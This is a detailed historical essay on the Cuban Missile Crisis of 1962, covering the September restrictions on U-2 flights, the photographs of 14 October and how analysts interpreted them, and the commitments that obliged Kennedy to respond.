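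This sequence was reasonable at the time, because the CIA had photographed the west on 29 August and now wanted to know whether the Soviets were building air defences across the whole island. The first MRBM equipment would not reach San Cristóbal for another week.

The meeting did damage by discouraging the CIA from making later requests. Carter said several times during the meeting that once this search was complete, the agency would want to go back over the known SA-2 sites. According to Ledford, nobody gave him a conclusive answer. Lehman found no written decision against such flights either, although the CIA had to promise that the four new routes would avoid the sites. In *White House Meeting on 10 September 1962 on Cuban Overflights*, Kirkpatrick (1963), the CIA's executive director, told McCone that the agency's representatives had taken the meeting as guidance to avoid incidents and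 keep away from areas with SA-2s. They therefore never put forward McCone's 7 September recommendation for frequent repeat flights.

Bundy could therefore truthfully claim afterwards that Kennedy had authorised every flight requested, but the CIA had stopped requesting flights it expected him to refuse. As a result, nobody had to reject a mission over western Cuba or explain in writing why the country could do without one. The risks also favoured caution, because the loss of an aircraft would be in the newspapers the next day and the officials who had approved the flight would have to answer for it, while failing to photograph a missile site would have no immediate consequences.

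Even McCone did not realise how far the flights had been cut back until he returned to Washington in late September, according to Holland. The cables he had received in France never mentioned the change, and in December he was still asking who had ordered it.

### Bad weather

The four flights should have taken a few days. Lehman counted 26 days from 12 September, when the CIA could first have flown any of them, to 7 October, when it finished. The weather was bad on 20 of those days. Flights succeeded on four days, a mission turned back on another, and on the remaining day the crew was preparing for a flight the next day. A U-2 took off for the Isle of Pines on 17 September, but cloud completely covered its targets. The first successful flight was on 26 September.

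The background paper that McCone sent out in 1963 says that the delay in completing the coverage was "due solely" to unfavourable weather. Coffey, reviewing a later book by Holland and the historian David Barrett, blames the photo gap on Bundy and Rusk's restrictions instead. Weather explains most of the time it took to complete the four flights, but not the failure to photograph San Cristóbal. None of the flights went near it, so the CIA would have found no missiles there even if it had flown all four in clear weather in mid-September.

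Lehman's 20 days of bad weather also don't describe conditions over San Cristóbal. He counted days when the weather was bad over the areas that the programme had yet to cover, which did not include San Cristóbal. Much of Cuba was cloudy for most of September, so a flight over San Cristóbal might well have had to wait too. But on 29 September the sky was clear enough for a successful flight over the Isle of Pines, off the coast south of San Cristóbal.

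"Bad weather" included weather that fell short of the CIA's own standard, which allowed a U-2 to launch only if forecasters expected less than 25 per cent cloud over most of the important targets. The rule made sense when approvals were scarce and each flight had to produce as much as possible. Ledford wrote in the CIA memorandum that after 14 October the air force flew many of its missions over Cuba in far worse conditions than those that had grounded the CIA's aircraft. By then the government wanted photographs badly enough to accept cloudier ones.

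Splitting one flight into four exposed the programme more to the weather, since it now needed four successful days. It is hard to say how much this delayed the search, because a short flight can use a local break in the cloud, while a long one needs clear skies over much more of the island at once. At best, if the whole route had been clear on 26 September, the original flight would have finished the search that day, eleven days earlier than the four flights did. The forecasts may not have allowed it.

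Any such delay also held up the next request. Kennedy always insisted that the agency finish the flights he had approved before asking for more, according to the later CIA director Richard Helms, whom Holland cites. Lehman concludes that the 10 September decision and the weather together postponed any discussion of what to do next until early October.

Other ways of photographing the island did not fill the gap in coverage. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, did not want low-level flights considered until he had seen the results from the U-2s. The Special Group agreed to consider a drone, but nobody flew one. A reconnaissance satellite photographed western Cuba on 1 October, but cloud covered much of the area. War on the Rocks explains that the satellite's camera could not have shown the missile sites clearly enough even without cloud.

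### Did the September estimate keep the limits in place?

On 20 September, the day after USIB approved the estimate that missiles were unlikely, Carter asked to have the flight restrictions reconsidered. Rusk easily put him off. Holland argues that Carter could not reverse the restrictions, especially once the estimate had confirmed what most officials already believed. Lehman found no sign that anyone had cited the estimate against the flights, and no evidence that it inhibited any later decision.

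The estimate cannot have caused the restrictions, because Rusk and Bundy imposed them nine days before USIB approved it. Lehman treats the estimate as a symptom of the state of mind in Washington in the first half of September, which had also produced the restrictions. On this view, Rusk would have turned Carter down on 20 September even if the agencies had written a different estimate the day before.

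Lehman's evidence is limited, though, because he was looking for documents and officials made several of the important decisions without leaving any. Nobody wrote down a ban on flights over SA-2 sites, yet the CIA behaved as if there were one. No minutes survive of McCone's meeting with the Kennedy brothers on 26 September, when he may have asked for the restrictions to be lifted. If Rusk or Bundy used the estimate in a conversation like that, Lehman would probably not have found out.

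Bundy's known views give Holland some support. In late September McCone met him in Paris and attacked the estimate's main assumption, that Moscow would not take such a risk, but Bundy did not change his mind. On 5 October McCone complained to him that the intelligence agencies could no longer say with confidence whether the Soviets were building offensive weapons in Cuba. Bundy seemed to McCone relaxed about the lack of hard information, and replied that he did not think the Soviets would go that far. This opinion matched the agencies' agreed judgement, but Bundy could have held it without reading the estimate, since most of the government's experts on the Soviet Union shared it.

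Holland's claim is plausible in a modest form. The estimate left Carter in a weak position, because he was asking senior officials to risk an international incident to look for something his own colleagues had just called improbable. But it did not make the restrictions irreversible. The estimate was still in force, unchanged, when the Special Group recommended a flight over western Cuba on 9 October. By then McCone was back and there were reports from people who had seen the missiles.

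McCone's own assumption that the missiles would come only after the air defences were finished may have done as much harm as the estimate. According to Lehman, senior officials always discussed the danger in these terms. They seemed to have time as long as the SA-2 network was incomplete.

### The limits on circulating reports

While the flights avoided the west, reports from people on the ground began to point to it. By Lehman's dating, the CIA circulated the first convoy report on 21 September and received the second on the 27th. These reports might have shown senior officials why they needed to look there again, but several rules made it hard for analysts to tell them.

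Kennedy began restricting information about Cuba before there was any evidence of offensive missiles. When Carter told the White House about the SA-2 sites on 31 August, Kennedy telephoned him to ask how many people knew. According to a memorandum in the CIA collection, he wanted the information put back in the box and nailed tight. The next day Carter let a few more people see it so that they could prepare a briefing for Kennedy, with instructions not to act on what they read. The White House announced the SA-2s on 4 September. Two days later it imposed another freeze, on news of the site at Banes.

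The agency heads then banned publishing anything about offensive weapons without their approval. Analysts could keep studying the subject, and senior policy officials would receive briefings. The agency heads feared that a leaked report, even a false one, would force Kennedy to act in a major crisis. They issued the ban orally at first and put it in writing only on 11 October.

Lehman's report presents the restrictions as the agency heads' initiative. But in a covering note he warned the CIA's executive director about "my attempt" to "write around the President's role" in the paragraphs that describe them. Holland says that Kennedy's order of 1 September made official a practice the CIA had already begun, and that Carter pretended the order was his own. Kennedy therefore probably had more to do with the restrictions than Lehman's main text suggests and, if so, helped to cut himself off from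 the analysts' suspicions.

The August rule that NPIC must first check any report of missile bases was also still in force. NPIC could not check reports about San Cristóbal, because the only film was from 29 August, before the missiles arrived. The analysts requested new photographs and waited. They were not cleared for the U-2 programme, so they could not know that it was leaving out western Cuba and running weeks behind schedule. Lehman thinks that even without the agency heads' ban, they might have put off publishing day after day, expecting photographs that nobody had authorised.

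The analysts could not publish their suspicion without a photograph, and the Special Group, which could order one, had not heard the suspicion. A direct conversation between them would have solved the problem, but secrecy rules prevented it.

### The meetings of 4 and 9 October

McCone broke the deadlock before he had a specific target. Arthur Lundahl, the head of NPIC, had asked his staff for a map of the areas U-2s had photographed since early September. It showed that large parts of Cuba had not been covered. Lundahl remembered that McCone "nearly came out of his chair" on seeing the map and said he would take it with him.

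McCone told the Special Group on 4 October that nobody had photographed the western end of Cuba for more than a month. The CIA therefore could not say whether the Soviets were creating an offensive capability there. He thought it wrong to avoid the SA-2s, which were "almost certainly not operational". The group then argued, "with some heat" according to McCone's notes, about whether it had imposed any limits. It had not formally done so. The limits had come from Rusk and Bundy, who were not at the meeting.

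McCone recorded that the group agreed it could not accept restrictions that would prevent it from learning all it reasonably could about military installations in Cuba. But the State Department's representative, U. Alexis Johnson, persuaded the others to wait for a report on ways to photograph the island from the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which managed spy satellites and aircraft. The report took another five days.

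Meanwhile, the analysts' target card for San Cristóbal was on its way to more senior officials, but it was not yet central to the argument. On 5 October COMOR listed the military installations it was most worried about and put reported ballistic missiles third, behind SA-2 sites and coastal missiles. It was more direct in its 8 October memorandum to the NRO, where it wrote that recent reports from observers in Cuba of what they believed to be MRBMs "must be confirmed or denied by photo coverage".

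When the Special Group met again on 9 October, the NRO's first recommendation was to send a U-2 over the suspected MRBM site as soon as the weather allowed. To test the danger to later flights, the aircraft would also pass over the SA-2 site that seemed closest to being operational. If the SA-2 site did not react, several U-2s could then fly together to photograph the rest of western Cuba.

Ledford told the group that the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba was about 1 in 6. If every flight had carried the same, independent risk, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in four flights would have been 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52 per cent. This helps explain why the group recommended a single flight and left the rest until it knew the result.

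The figure was probably too high for the flight the group approved. Holland thinks it referred to a long flight over the island, while this one would cross western Cuba quickly from south to north. A Soviet general, Anatoli Gribkov, later wrote that commanders in Cuba were not yet allowed to switch on the integrated air-defence system, without which a single SA-2 site had little chance of hitting a U-2. Nobody in Washington could rely on that in October, and on the 27th, after the system came into operation, the Soviets shot down a U-2 over Cuba.

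Participants later disagreed about the purpose of the flight. In December 1962 McCone wrote that it would be "erroneous" to suggest that the aircraft went where it did because anyone suspected missiles there. His background paper of February 1963 describes a flight to test the SA-2s, on a route drawn to cover the suspicious area as well. Lehman says that covering San Cristóbal was the main purpose, and he had revised an earlier draft to make this clear.

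Lehman has the better evidence about the route, since the NRO's recommendation named the suspected missile site first. McCone's objection still matters, because he had demanded an end to the restrictions on principle and would have done so without any report from San Cristóbal. His pressure got the Special Group to reconsider the limits. The witnesses' reports then gave the group a particular place to look, which mattered because it would approve only one flight.

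### From approval to photograph

Kennedy approved the flight promptly, but the weather forecasts were unfavourable from 10 to 13 October. On the 12th the government transferred the mission from the CIA to the air force's Strategic Air Command because it thought that, if the aircraft came down, the public would be slightly more likely to believe a cover story about an ordinary air force pilot. Holland attributes part of the delay to the time needed to train an air force pilot on the CIA's more powerful U-2, but Lehman saw no reason to think that the transfer had delayed the flight.

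Major Richard Heyser flew the mission on 14 October and took 928 photographs in six minutes. He flew at an angle to the planned route, but by luck the two paths crossed over San Cristóbal.

The 27 days between the first opportunity and the photograph divide up as follows, using Lehman's dates:

| Period | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 17–27 September | 10 | The report of the second convoy travels from Cuba to Washington. |
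| 27 September–3 October | 6 | Analysts connect the two convoy reports and write the target card. |
| 3–9 October | 6 | The request passes through COMOR, USIB and the Special Group. |
| 9–14 October | 5 | The flight waits for better weather. |

The longest delay was in getting a witness's report to Washington, and officials there could have done little to shorten it. But they needed the report only because they had stopped routine flights over western Cuba. Before the SA-2s appeared, a U-2 had usually crossed the whole island about every two weeks, whether or not anyone had reported something suspicious. On that schedule, a U-2 would have passed over San Cristóbal by about the beginning of October, cloud permitting. Under the restrictions, the flight had to wait until someone had seen the missiles on the road, got word out of Cuba and been believed.

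## How did the photographs settle the question?

Major Heyser began crossing western Cuba at 7.37 on the morning of Sunday 14 October, about 60 miles west of Havana. Kent (1972) gives that time and traces the film's path in *The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*. The 928 pictures covered a strip 75 miles wide, and the best had a resolution of about three feet. Heyser landed near Orlando, Florida, and a courier aircraft took the film to a navy laboratory at Suitland, Maryland. Technicians there worked through the night, developing the negatives and copying them onto clear acetate for interpreters to study over a light table. The first copies reached NPIC just before ten o'clock on Monday morning.

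By four that afternoon the interpreters were almost certain they had found large surface-to-surface missiles. Defense Media Network quotes Lundahl as telling them that if he and they were right, "we are sitting on the biggest story of our time".

### Telling the President

Kennedy had already given Carter and Cline orders about how to report such news, during the scare over the site at Banes in September. Cline then instructed NPIC to bring him any evidence of new offensive weapons as soon as it had identified the type. Nobody was to pass it on without his approval. Cline described what followed in a memorandum of 27 October, CIA's *Notification of NSC Officials of Intelligence on Missile Bases in Cuba* (1962).

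When Cline got back to his office at 5.30 p.m. on 15 October from a conference with Commonwealth intelligence officers, a group of photo-interpreters and military analysts was waiting for him. They agreed that they had found a base for missiles with a range of more than 350 miles, and after going through their evidence he agreed too. McCone was away again, in California for the funeral of his wife's son, so Cline found Carter at a reception for the conference and told him there. Carter was about to have dinner with the head of the DIA and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He said he would tell them both, and Bundy too if he was there.

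At about 9.30 the analysts telephoned Cline and told him, in guarded terms, that the missiles probably had a range of 700 miles and possibly 1,000. He asked them to write a report and be ready early the next morning. A few minutes later he decided that the White House and the State Department should not wait until morning to be told. He rang Bundy, who had not seen Carter, and described the discovery in veiled language because the line was not secure. Bundy understood at once. Cline also rang Hilsman, who took longer to realise that he meant MRBMs and not aircraft, and who then telephoned Rusk.

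Bundy, the President's own adviser, therefore heard that night only because Cline changed his mind. Bundy decided not to disturb Kennedy until morning, which Kent describes as giving the President a night's rest and the interpreters a night's more work. The analysts had already settled on a likely range before Cline's call, so the extra night mainly produced a written report and a map of the cities within reach. Waiting delayed the news to Kennedy by about eleven hours. Bundy told him at 8.45 on Tuesday, according to the John F. Kennedy Library. Cline briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy in Bundy's office that morning and recorded his first comment as "one four-letter word, off the record".

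Accounts of these two days differ on the times. Kent says the CIA reached Bundy at about nine in the evening, while Cline and Lehman say about ten. Cline's time is probably more accurate, because he made the call and wrote about it within a fortnight, whereas Kent published his account ten years later. For the President's briefing on 16 October, Cline and Lehman give eleven o'clock, but Cline was not there and was repeating the time Bundy had planned. Carter, who opened the briefing, wrote the next day that it began at 11.45, and the transcript of Kennedy's secret recording gives 11.50.

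Cline wrote his memorandum because Kennedy had telephoned him at a dinner party on 25 October to ask about a rumour that the CIA had kept the evidence for several days before telling the president. Cline had an obvious interest in denying the rumour. But the accounts differ by only an hour or so, and in all of them Kennedy heard within a day of NPIC receiving the film.

### What the interpreters recognised

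None of the pictures showed an uncovered missile. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022), a monograph for the Association of Former Intelligence Officers, explains that the interpreters saw transporters and other equipment they associated with Soviet medium-range ballistic missiles. The CIA's first written assessment, which the agency later printed in *Crisis, 16-28 October 1962*, describes two sites in the hills some 50 nautical miles from Havana, with a military camp nearby. The two sites held a total of 14 long trailers, all with canvas over their loads.

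The interpreters began by measuring. For a camera pointing straight down, the calculation is simple:

*true length = length on the film × height of the aircraft ÷ focal length of the lens*

The objects under the canvas measured 67 feet, while an SA-2 is only about 35 feet long. With a 36-inch lens at 70,000 feet, one foot on the film represents about 23,000 feet on the ground, so a 67-foot object is less than a millimetre long in the image. But the pictures had a resolution of three feet, so the interpreters could hardly confuse the objects with SA-2s.

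The analysts had more trouble telling which MRBM they had found. Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist at the CIA, told Kennedy it could be either the SS-3, which was about 68 feet long and had a range of up to 700 miles, or the SS-4, which was about 73 feet long and could fly 1,100 miles. The measured length matched the SS-3, but it matched the SS-4 equally well if the crews had not yet attached the nose cones, which added four or five feet. So the analysts were sure on the first day that these were MRBMs but did not know whether the missiles could reach Washington.

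The layout of the equipment supported the measurement. At the more advanced site, the interpreters found four objects that looked like erectors, the machines that raise a missile upright from its trailer for firing. They were spread over about 2,000 feet, and one of the trailers had backed up to a launching position. An SA-2 site, by contrast, had six launchers grouped around a radar.

The CIA could compare the pictures from Heyser's flight with photographs of missiles that the Soviet army had driven through Moscow in parades. The National Security Archive's *First U 2 Photographs of Soviet Missiles in Cuba 1962* (2022) includes one of these parade photographs, of an SS-4 in Red Square, with the first pictures from the flight. According to Heitchue, the refugee who saw the convoy of 12 September had picked out the SS-4 from parade photographs. His identification and NPIC's therefore relied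 partly on the same reference pictures, though NPIC could also measure what it saw.

The CIA also had technical manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the United States and Britain. Analysts can see at a parade what a missile looks like on its trailer, but from a manual they can also learn how a crew lays out a site and how long each step of preparation takes. It is hard to know how much the manuals contributed here, because the CIA concealed their source behind the code word IRONBARK. The joint evaluation of 18 October has that word on its cover, so it probably draws on Penkovsky's material, but it does not identify which judgements depended on that material.

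### Kennedy's questions

Lundahl and Graybeal showed the photographs to Kennedy and his advisers shortly before noon on 16 October. The John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* includes a transcript, but the recording is poor in places and the library warns readers to check quotations against the tape. After Lundahl described the sites, Kennedy asked him how he knew this was a medium-range ballistic missile. Lundahl said he could tell from its length, and Graybeal brought out the parade photographs and explained the nose cones.

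Kennedy then asked whether the missile was ready to fire, and Graybeal said no. Kennedy began to ask how long they had and added, "We can't tell, I take it". Graybeal agreed. He said the crews needed a hard, stable surface, which could be concrete, asphalt or packed earth, so they did not have to wait for elaborate construction.

McNamara thought it extremely unlikely that the Soviets could fire the missiles within hours, or even within a day or two. Nobody had found a fence or a storage site, and he could not believe that the Soviets would leave nuclear warheads on an unfenced site. Another participant, probably General Taylor, asked whether the site could already be operational except for the fence. Graybeal replied that if the crews had finished checking the equipment, they could fire the one missile near an erector in two to three hours, but he did not know whether they had finished.

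These answers sounded very different but were consistent. Graybeal believed the missiles were not ready, but he knew his photographs could not rule out that they were. Kennedy asked whether this was the only missile base they knew of, and the briefers said it was, counting the three neighbouring sites as one.

### From one flight to many

McNamara recommended that Kennedy approve as many flights as it took to photograph the whole island, including repeats of any that clouds had spoiled. Kennedy agreed. In September the CIA had needed 26 days to complete four cautious flights, but on 17 October alone six U-2s flew over Cuba.

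At 9 p.m. on 18 October, NPIC and two technical intelligence committees issued a joint evaluation based on the flights of 14 and 15 October and a first look at the film from the 17th. They had concluded that the missiles were SS-4s, with a range of 1,020 nautical miles. They counted eight launchers and 16 missiles at two launch sites, all under Soviet control, and thought the total would probably rise to 32 missiles within a week or so. They had also found eight fixed launch pads under construction near Havana, probably for SS-5 IRBMs, which could reach almost any target in the United States and might be ready in December.

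The judgement about readiness had changed most. Two days earlier, the briefers had told Kennedy that the missiles were not ready. Now the committees wrote that the SS-4s "must be considered operational now" and that their crews could launch them within 18 hours of a decision, then fire again from each launcher within five hours. The crews had made progress, but the committees were also using "operational" more loosely, to include missiles that still needed most of a day's preparation. An official reading only the word "operational" might have thought the Soviets could fire at once.

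The flights continued, and the CIA's volume of documents lists nine supplements to the evaluation by 28 October. From 23 October, navy jets also photographed the sites from about 1,000 feet. Michael Dobbs, in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Photographs That Prevented World War III*, says these pictures were far clearer than the U-2's and were most important for showing, day by day, how close each site was to being ready. In a memorandum of 27 October, published by the Office of the Historian, the CIA reported that five MRBM sites appeared fully operational. Garthoff's *The Military Significance of the Soviet Missile Bases in Cuba*, written the same day, put the number of MRBM launchers at 24.

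| | 16 October | 18 October | 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of MRBM | SS-3 or SS-4 | SS-4 | SS-4 |
| MRBM launchers | 4 probable | 8 | 24 |
| Readiness | Probably not ready; exact state unknown | Able to launch within 18 hours of a decision | 20 of the 24 launchers believed fully operational |

Soviet air-defence crews, whose tracking radar was switched off until 26 October, did little to stop any of this. Heitchue quotes a report in which General Igor Statsenko, who commanded the missile units in Cuba, complained that the Americans had watched his men from the air throughout the deployment.

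### Why people believed it

On the morning of 16 October Rusk admitted that he and his colleagues "had not really believed" the Soviets would go this far. He said he still could see no rational reason for it unless Moscow had badly misjudged how much Cuba mattered to Americans. Kennedy guessed that the Soviets must be dissatisfied with their long-range missiles. In September the estimators had reasoned from Moscow's motives and concluded that it would not send missiles because doing so would be foolish. With the photographs, officials could accept that the missiles were there even if they still thought it foolish to send them.

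The photographs were such strong evidence that earlier opinions mattered much less, and the estimators and McCone had little left to disagree about. In the earlier illustration, the refugee reports barely changed the odds. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that photographs like these were a thousand times as likely if there were MRBMs in Cuba as if there were none. By Bayes's theorem, someone who had started at 1 per cent would now be at about 91 per cent, and someone who had started at 20 per cent would be above 99.

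The interpreters might still have misread the film, or the Soviets might have set out dummies. Further flights could test both. Interpreters could also compare new film with old. When they found two more launch sites near Santa Clara on 18 October, they could show that neither had been there on 5 September. Analysts could question a refugee again, but they could not send him back to check what he had seen. NPIC's staff came from the CIA, the DIA and the armed services, and the two technical committees added their own expertise. But they were all studying the same film, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among several independent witnesses.

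The photographs also had to convince foreign governments and newspapers. On 22 October the CIA sent officers with copies to Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. One of the officers was Kent, whose Board had judged the missiles unlikely a month before. Chester Cooper, who went to London, reported that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, looked at the pictures for only a few seconds and said that if the President was convinced, that was good enough for him. Hugh Gaitskell, the leader of the opposition, had suspected Kennedy of passing off anti-aircraft missiles as offensive weapons, but he admitted he had been wrong after Cooper showed him the photographs.

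British newspapers were almost all sceptical on the morning of 23 October. Cooper showed their reporters the photographs that afternoon and thought he had convinced them. He was judging his own performance, but the next morning's papers printed the photographs widely. Air Ministry officers had also examined them for themselves on the 23rd. Most other people had to trust NPIC's reading as well as the photographs, because untrained viewers saw only small shapes in a field until an interpreter explained them.

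### What the photographs did not show

The interpreters never found the nuclear warheads, although Kennedy asked about them repeatedly. The CIA inferred that the missiles were meant to carry them because an SS-4, which it expected to land a mile or more from its target, would be a poor way to deliver ordinary explosives. The joint evaluation rightly separated its finding of no positive evidence of warheads in Cuba from its judgment that "one must assume" they could be available. A CIA study in 1964 still could not establish from the American evidence whether any warheads had arrived.

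Soviet officers later confirmed that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. After interviewing some of them and examining thousands of frames of the original film, Dobbs concluded that 36 warheads for medium-range missiles, each about 70 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, were at Bejucal, a few miles south of Havana's airport. Early in the crisis a CIA briefer had called Bejucal the "best candidate" for a nuclear store. The interpreters lost interest because it had only one fence, whereas similar sites in the Soviet Union and the United States had several. They had also noticed six odd-looking vans there but did not realise that they carried warheads. According to the National Security Archive, NPIC later recognised such vans in pictures of a San Cristóbal missile site taken as early as 23 October.

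This was much the same mistake as in the September estimate. The estimators had assumed that Moscow would follow its usual practice about where it put missiles, and the interpreters assumed, as McNamara had on 16 October, that it would fence warhead stores in its usual way. The interpreters could measure a trailer, but they could recognise a warhead store only if it looked the way they expected.

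American intelligence also missed the size of the Soviet force, which Russian sources later put at 41,900 personnel. The President's Checklist of 18 September forecast about 4,200 Soviet technicians. Many men landed after that, but Heitchue still counts the underestimate among the main intelligence failures of the crisis. Interpreters could count tents and vehicles, but they could learn little from photographs about how many men were inside a building or below the deck of a passenger ship.

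The third gap was in short-range nuclear weapons, which Soviet commanders could have used against an invading army. On 25 October a navy pilot photographed a launcher for the FROG, a battlefield rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead, and the interpreters identified it correctly the next day. They did not know that its warheads were in a bunker near Managua, a town south of Havana. They had photographs of the bunker but thought it held ordinary munitions. On 27 October they reported no apparent change there, except that vines had grown on parts of the fence.

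Heitchue thinks these errors did not affect how the crisis ended but would have been devastating for American forces if Kennedy had ordered the invasion his military advisers wanted. But Dobbs suggests that if Kennedy had known there were warheads at Bejucal, he might have been tempted to bomb or seize the site, which could have strengthened his position or started a battle with the Soviet soldiers guarding it.

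## What obliged Kennedy to respond once the missiles were found?

The photographs of 14 October proved that the missiles were in Cuba, but not that the United States had to respond. Six weeks earlier, Bundy had considered this case and thought it might not have to. Yet at Kennedy's second meeting with his advisers on 16 October, none of them proposed simply accepting the missiles. Four things could have obliged him to respond: his constitutional office, the promises he had made in September, a resolution that Congress passed soon afterwards, and the elections due on 6 November.

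### Advice on where to draw the line

Kennedy's orders of 23 August, issued as National Security Action Memorandum 181, led to contingency plans for Cuba as well as the studies of what each kind of missile would mean. Officials were therefore working on possible American responses before a U-2 had photographed even an anti-aircraft site.

In a cable of 31 August, printed in the Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963*, John McSweeney of the American embassy in Moscow suggested that Washington approach the Soviets privately, perhaps through Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington. He wrote that he saw no reason for the deliveries to stop without a clear official sign of American concern. With a private warning, Kennedy could have shown Khrushchev where the limit lay without committing himself in front of American voters.

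Walt Rostow, who headed policy planning at the State Department, preferred to draw a public line. He was worried about Moscow, but also about the law. In *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*, Rostow (1962) told Bundy that without a clear legal basis, the government's own inhibitions would hold it back from using force. On 3 September he sent Kennedy a longer paper, which the Department of State also printed. It proposed announcing that the United States would not accept nuclear weapons, or the means of delivering them, in Cuba or its waters "without direct military riposte".

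Rostow did not want to base this on the Monroe Doctrine, President James Monroe's 1823 warning to European powers to keep out of the Americas. He thought most Americans would accept the doctrine as grounds for military action, but their allies would not. He preferred to rely on recent agreements among the American states. He hoped such a line would discourage further Soviet deliveries and also lay a basis for destroying Cuban communism by force in some circumstances.

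### What Kennedy promised

On 4 September Kennedy and his advisers went over a draft statement from the State Department (recording in *The Presidential Recordings*, Naftali and Zelikow, 2001). According to the draft, if the Soviets gave Castro's regime a "significant offensive capability", this would warrant "immediate and appropriate (forceful) action".

McNamara was uneasy about the statement. Cuba already had 16 MiG fighters that somebody could call offensive, and he expected more such weapons to arrive. He feared that members of Congress and the public would use the statement "as a lever" unless the government had already agreed on what it would do. Bundy said the preliminary analysis of a nuclear missile base gave him the feeling that "we wouldn't have to act". Rusk thought they would have to, and imagined a blockade to weaken Cuba before any troops landed.

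Robert Kennedy expected the build-up to continue and thought it very likely that the Soviets would eventually install a submarine base or surface-to-surface missiles. He wanted to address at once whether missiles would be grounds for a blockade or an invasion. If they would be, he wanted the President to say so publicly, because he thought a warning would make it harder for Moscow to send them. Rusk did not want to mention missiles specifically. He thought doing so would cause a panic that the facts did not justify, and that Moscow could more easily back away from a general warning without losing prestige.

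The published version took something from both. It named offensive missiles, as the President's brother wanted, but dropped the promise of immediate action. In his *Statement on Cuba* (Kennedy, 1962), the President announced the discovery of the anti-aircraft missiles and said there was no evidence of organised combat troops from the Soviet bloc, bases provided to Russia, offensive ground-to-ground missiles or any other significant offensive capability. "Were it to be otherwise," he added, "the gravest issues would arise."

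Nine days later he restored much of it. At *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1962) of 13 September, he said that if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union", the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies. A reporter asked whether he had a rule for telling an offensive force from a defensive one. Kennedy answered that if Cuba had the capacity to carry out offensive actions against the United States, "the United States would act". He said he would consult the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others on whether Cuba had reached that point, then notify the country and Congress.

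Kennedy had very nearly obliged himself to act. He had stated a condition for acting, reconnaissance could check at least the part about missiles, and he had said that he already had full authority to act. He had also promised to tell the public when the condition was met, so people could see whether he kept his word. He left open only what he would do.

The condition could bind Kennedy only once someone discovered that it had been met. The Soviet armoured units already in Cuba met another condition in the 4 September statement, but nobody in Washington had recognised them, so Kennedy was under no pressure to respond to them.

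### His office and the resolution

The simplest argument is constitutional, but Kennedy's office gave him the power to decide without determining whether he had to respond to the missiles, or how. As president and commander-in-chief, he could order ships and aircraft to act, and nobody else in the government could take the decision from him. When Bundy suggested on 4 September that a missile base might not require action, Rusk disagreed with him about policy and did not claim that the Constitution left the President no choice.

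Kennedy's authority was also limited in practice. McNamara warned on 16 October that mobilising for an invasion would go beyond what Congress had authorised, and that Kennedy would have to declare a national emergency.

Congress had by then adopted a position of its own. On 20 September, the day after USIB approved the September estimate, the Senate voted 86 to 1 for a joint resolution on Cuba, according to Voteview's *87th Congress > Senate > Vote 395*. It became *Public Law 87-733* (U.S. Congress, 1962) on 3 October. Its operative part is a single sentence declaring that the United States "is determined" to do three things:

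- to prevent the Cuban regime from extending its aggressive or subversive activities by force or the threat of force to any part of the hemisphere;
- to prevent the creation or use in Cuba of "an externally supported military capability endangering the security of the United States";
- to work with the Organization of American States and "freedom-loving Cubans" for Cuban self-determination.

The second of these covered the missiles. It applied to the "creation" of a capability as well as its use, so Kennedy could not have said that unfinished sites did not count. It also applied whether Cubans or Soviets controlled the weapons, as long as the support came from outside.

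But Congress had not ordered anyone to act. It did not mention the President in the operative sentence, set a deadline, say who would judge whether a capability endangered American security, or provide a penalty for inaction. The phrase "whatever means may be necessary, including the use of arms" applies only to the first item, on Cuban aggression. Congress also promised to prevent the military capability, but did not say by what means.

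Kennedy had not asked Congress for permission. When a reporter asked on 13 September whether a resolution confirming his authority would have any virtue, he said no, but that he would be glad for Congress to express its view. On 22 October he announced the quarantine under his constitutional authority "as endorsed by the Resolution of the Congress" (Monticello, *Kennedy primary sources*, 2017). He treated the Constitution as the source of his power and the resolution as support for using it, which fairly describes the resolution's legal weight.

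| Date and author | Condition | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September, Kennedy | Offensive missiles, a Russian base, bloc combat troops or another significant offensive capability | "The gravest issues would arise" |
| 13 September, Kennedy | A significant Soviet offensive base, or a Cuban capacity for offensive action against the United States | The United States "would act", and he would notify the country and Congress |
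| 3 October, Congress | An externally supported military capability that endangers American security | The United States "is determined" to prevent it |

The resolution therefore made inaction politically harder without forbidding it. A president who wanted to live with the missiles could have argued that they did not endanger American security, and his own secretary of defence would have supplied the argument. But he would have had to make that argument to 86 senators who had just voted for the resolution.

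### Keating and the election

The elections put most of their pressure on Kennedy before anyone found the missiles. In the week before Labor Day, Senators Kenneth Keating and Bourke Hickenlooper, both Republicans, claimed that the Soviet Union was turning Cuba into a missile base and that the administration was knowingly hiding this. The first charge went beyond any evidence the government had. The second was awkward for Kennedy because he had not yet announced the SA-2 sites.

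On 4 September Kennedy told his advisers that they could not let somebody else break the story of the SA-2s first. He wanted to brief the leaders of both parties that afternoon and then release a statement. He pointed out that once he announced the SA-2s, everyone would want to know what the government was going to do about them. Keating had helped to push Kennedy into saying publicly what he would not tolerate, without persuading him that there were ballistic missiles in Cuba.

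The pressure grew during September. The administration wanted authority to call up reservists, and had kept its resolution quiet until the Senate majority leader, Mike Mansfield, introduced it on the 7th. The Republican leadership began a campaign as soon as he did, according to *Monday, September 10, 1962*. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, had warned the president on the 5th that the election campaign "vastly heightens the pressures and emotions" over Cuba. Schlesinger was worried about a premature uprising against Castro, because he thought the United States would find it particularly hard to stand aside in an election season. It would also have been particularly hard to stand aside in an election season if missiles were found.

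It is harder to show that the election decided anything in October. At the meeting on the evening of the 16th, nobody argued while Kennedy was in the room that a response would win votes or that inaction would lose them. This is weak evidence that the election didn't matter, because Kennedy knew he was recording the meeting and politicians do not always say such things aloud. A better reason for doubt is that Kennedy would still have been bound by his promise and the resolution if the U-2 had found the missiles in late November, after the election.

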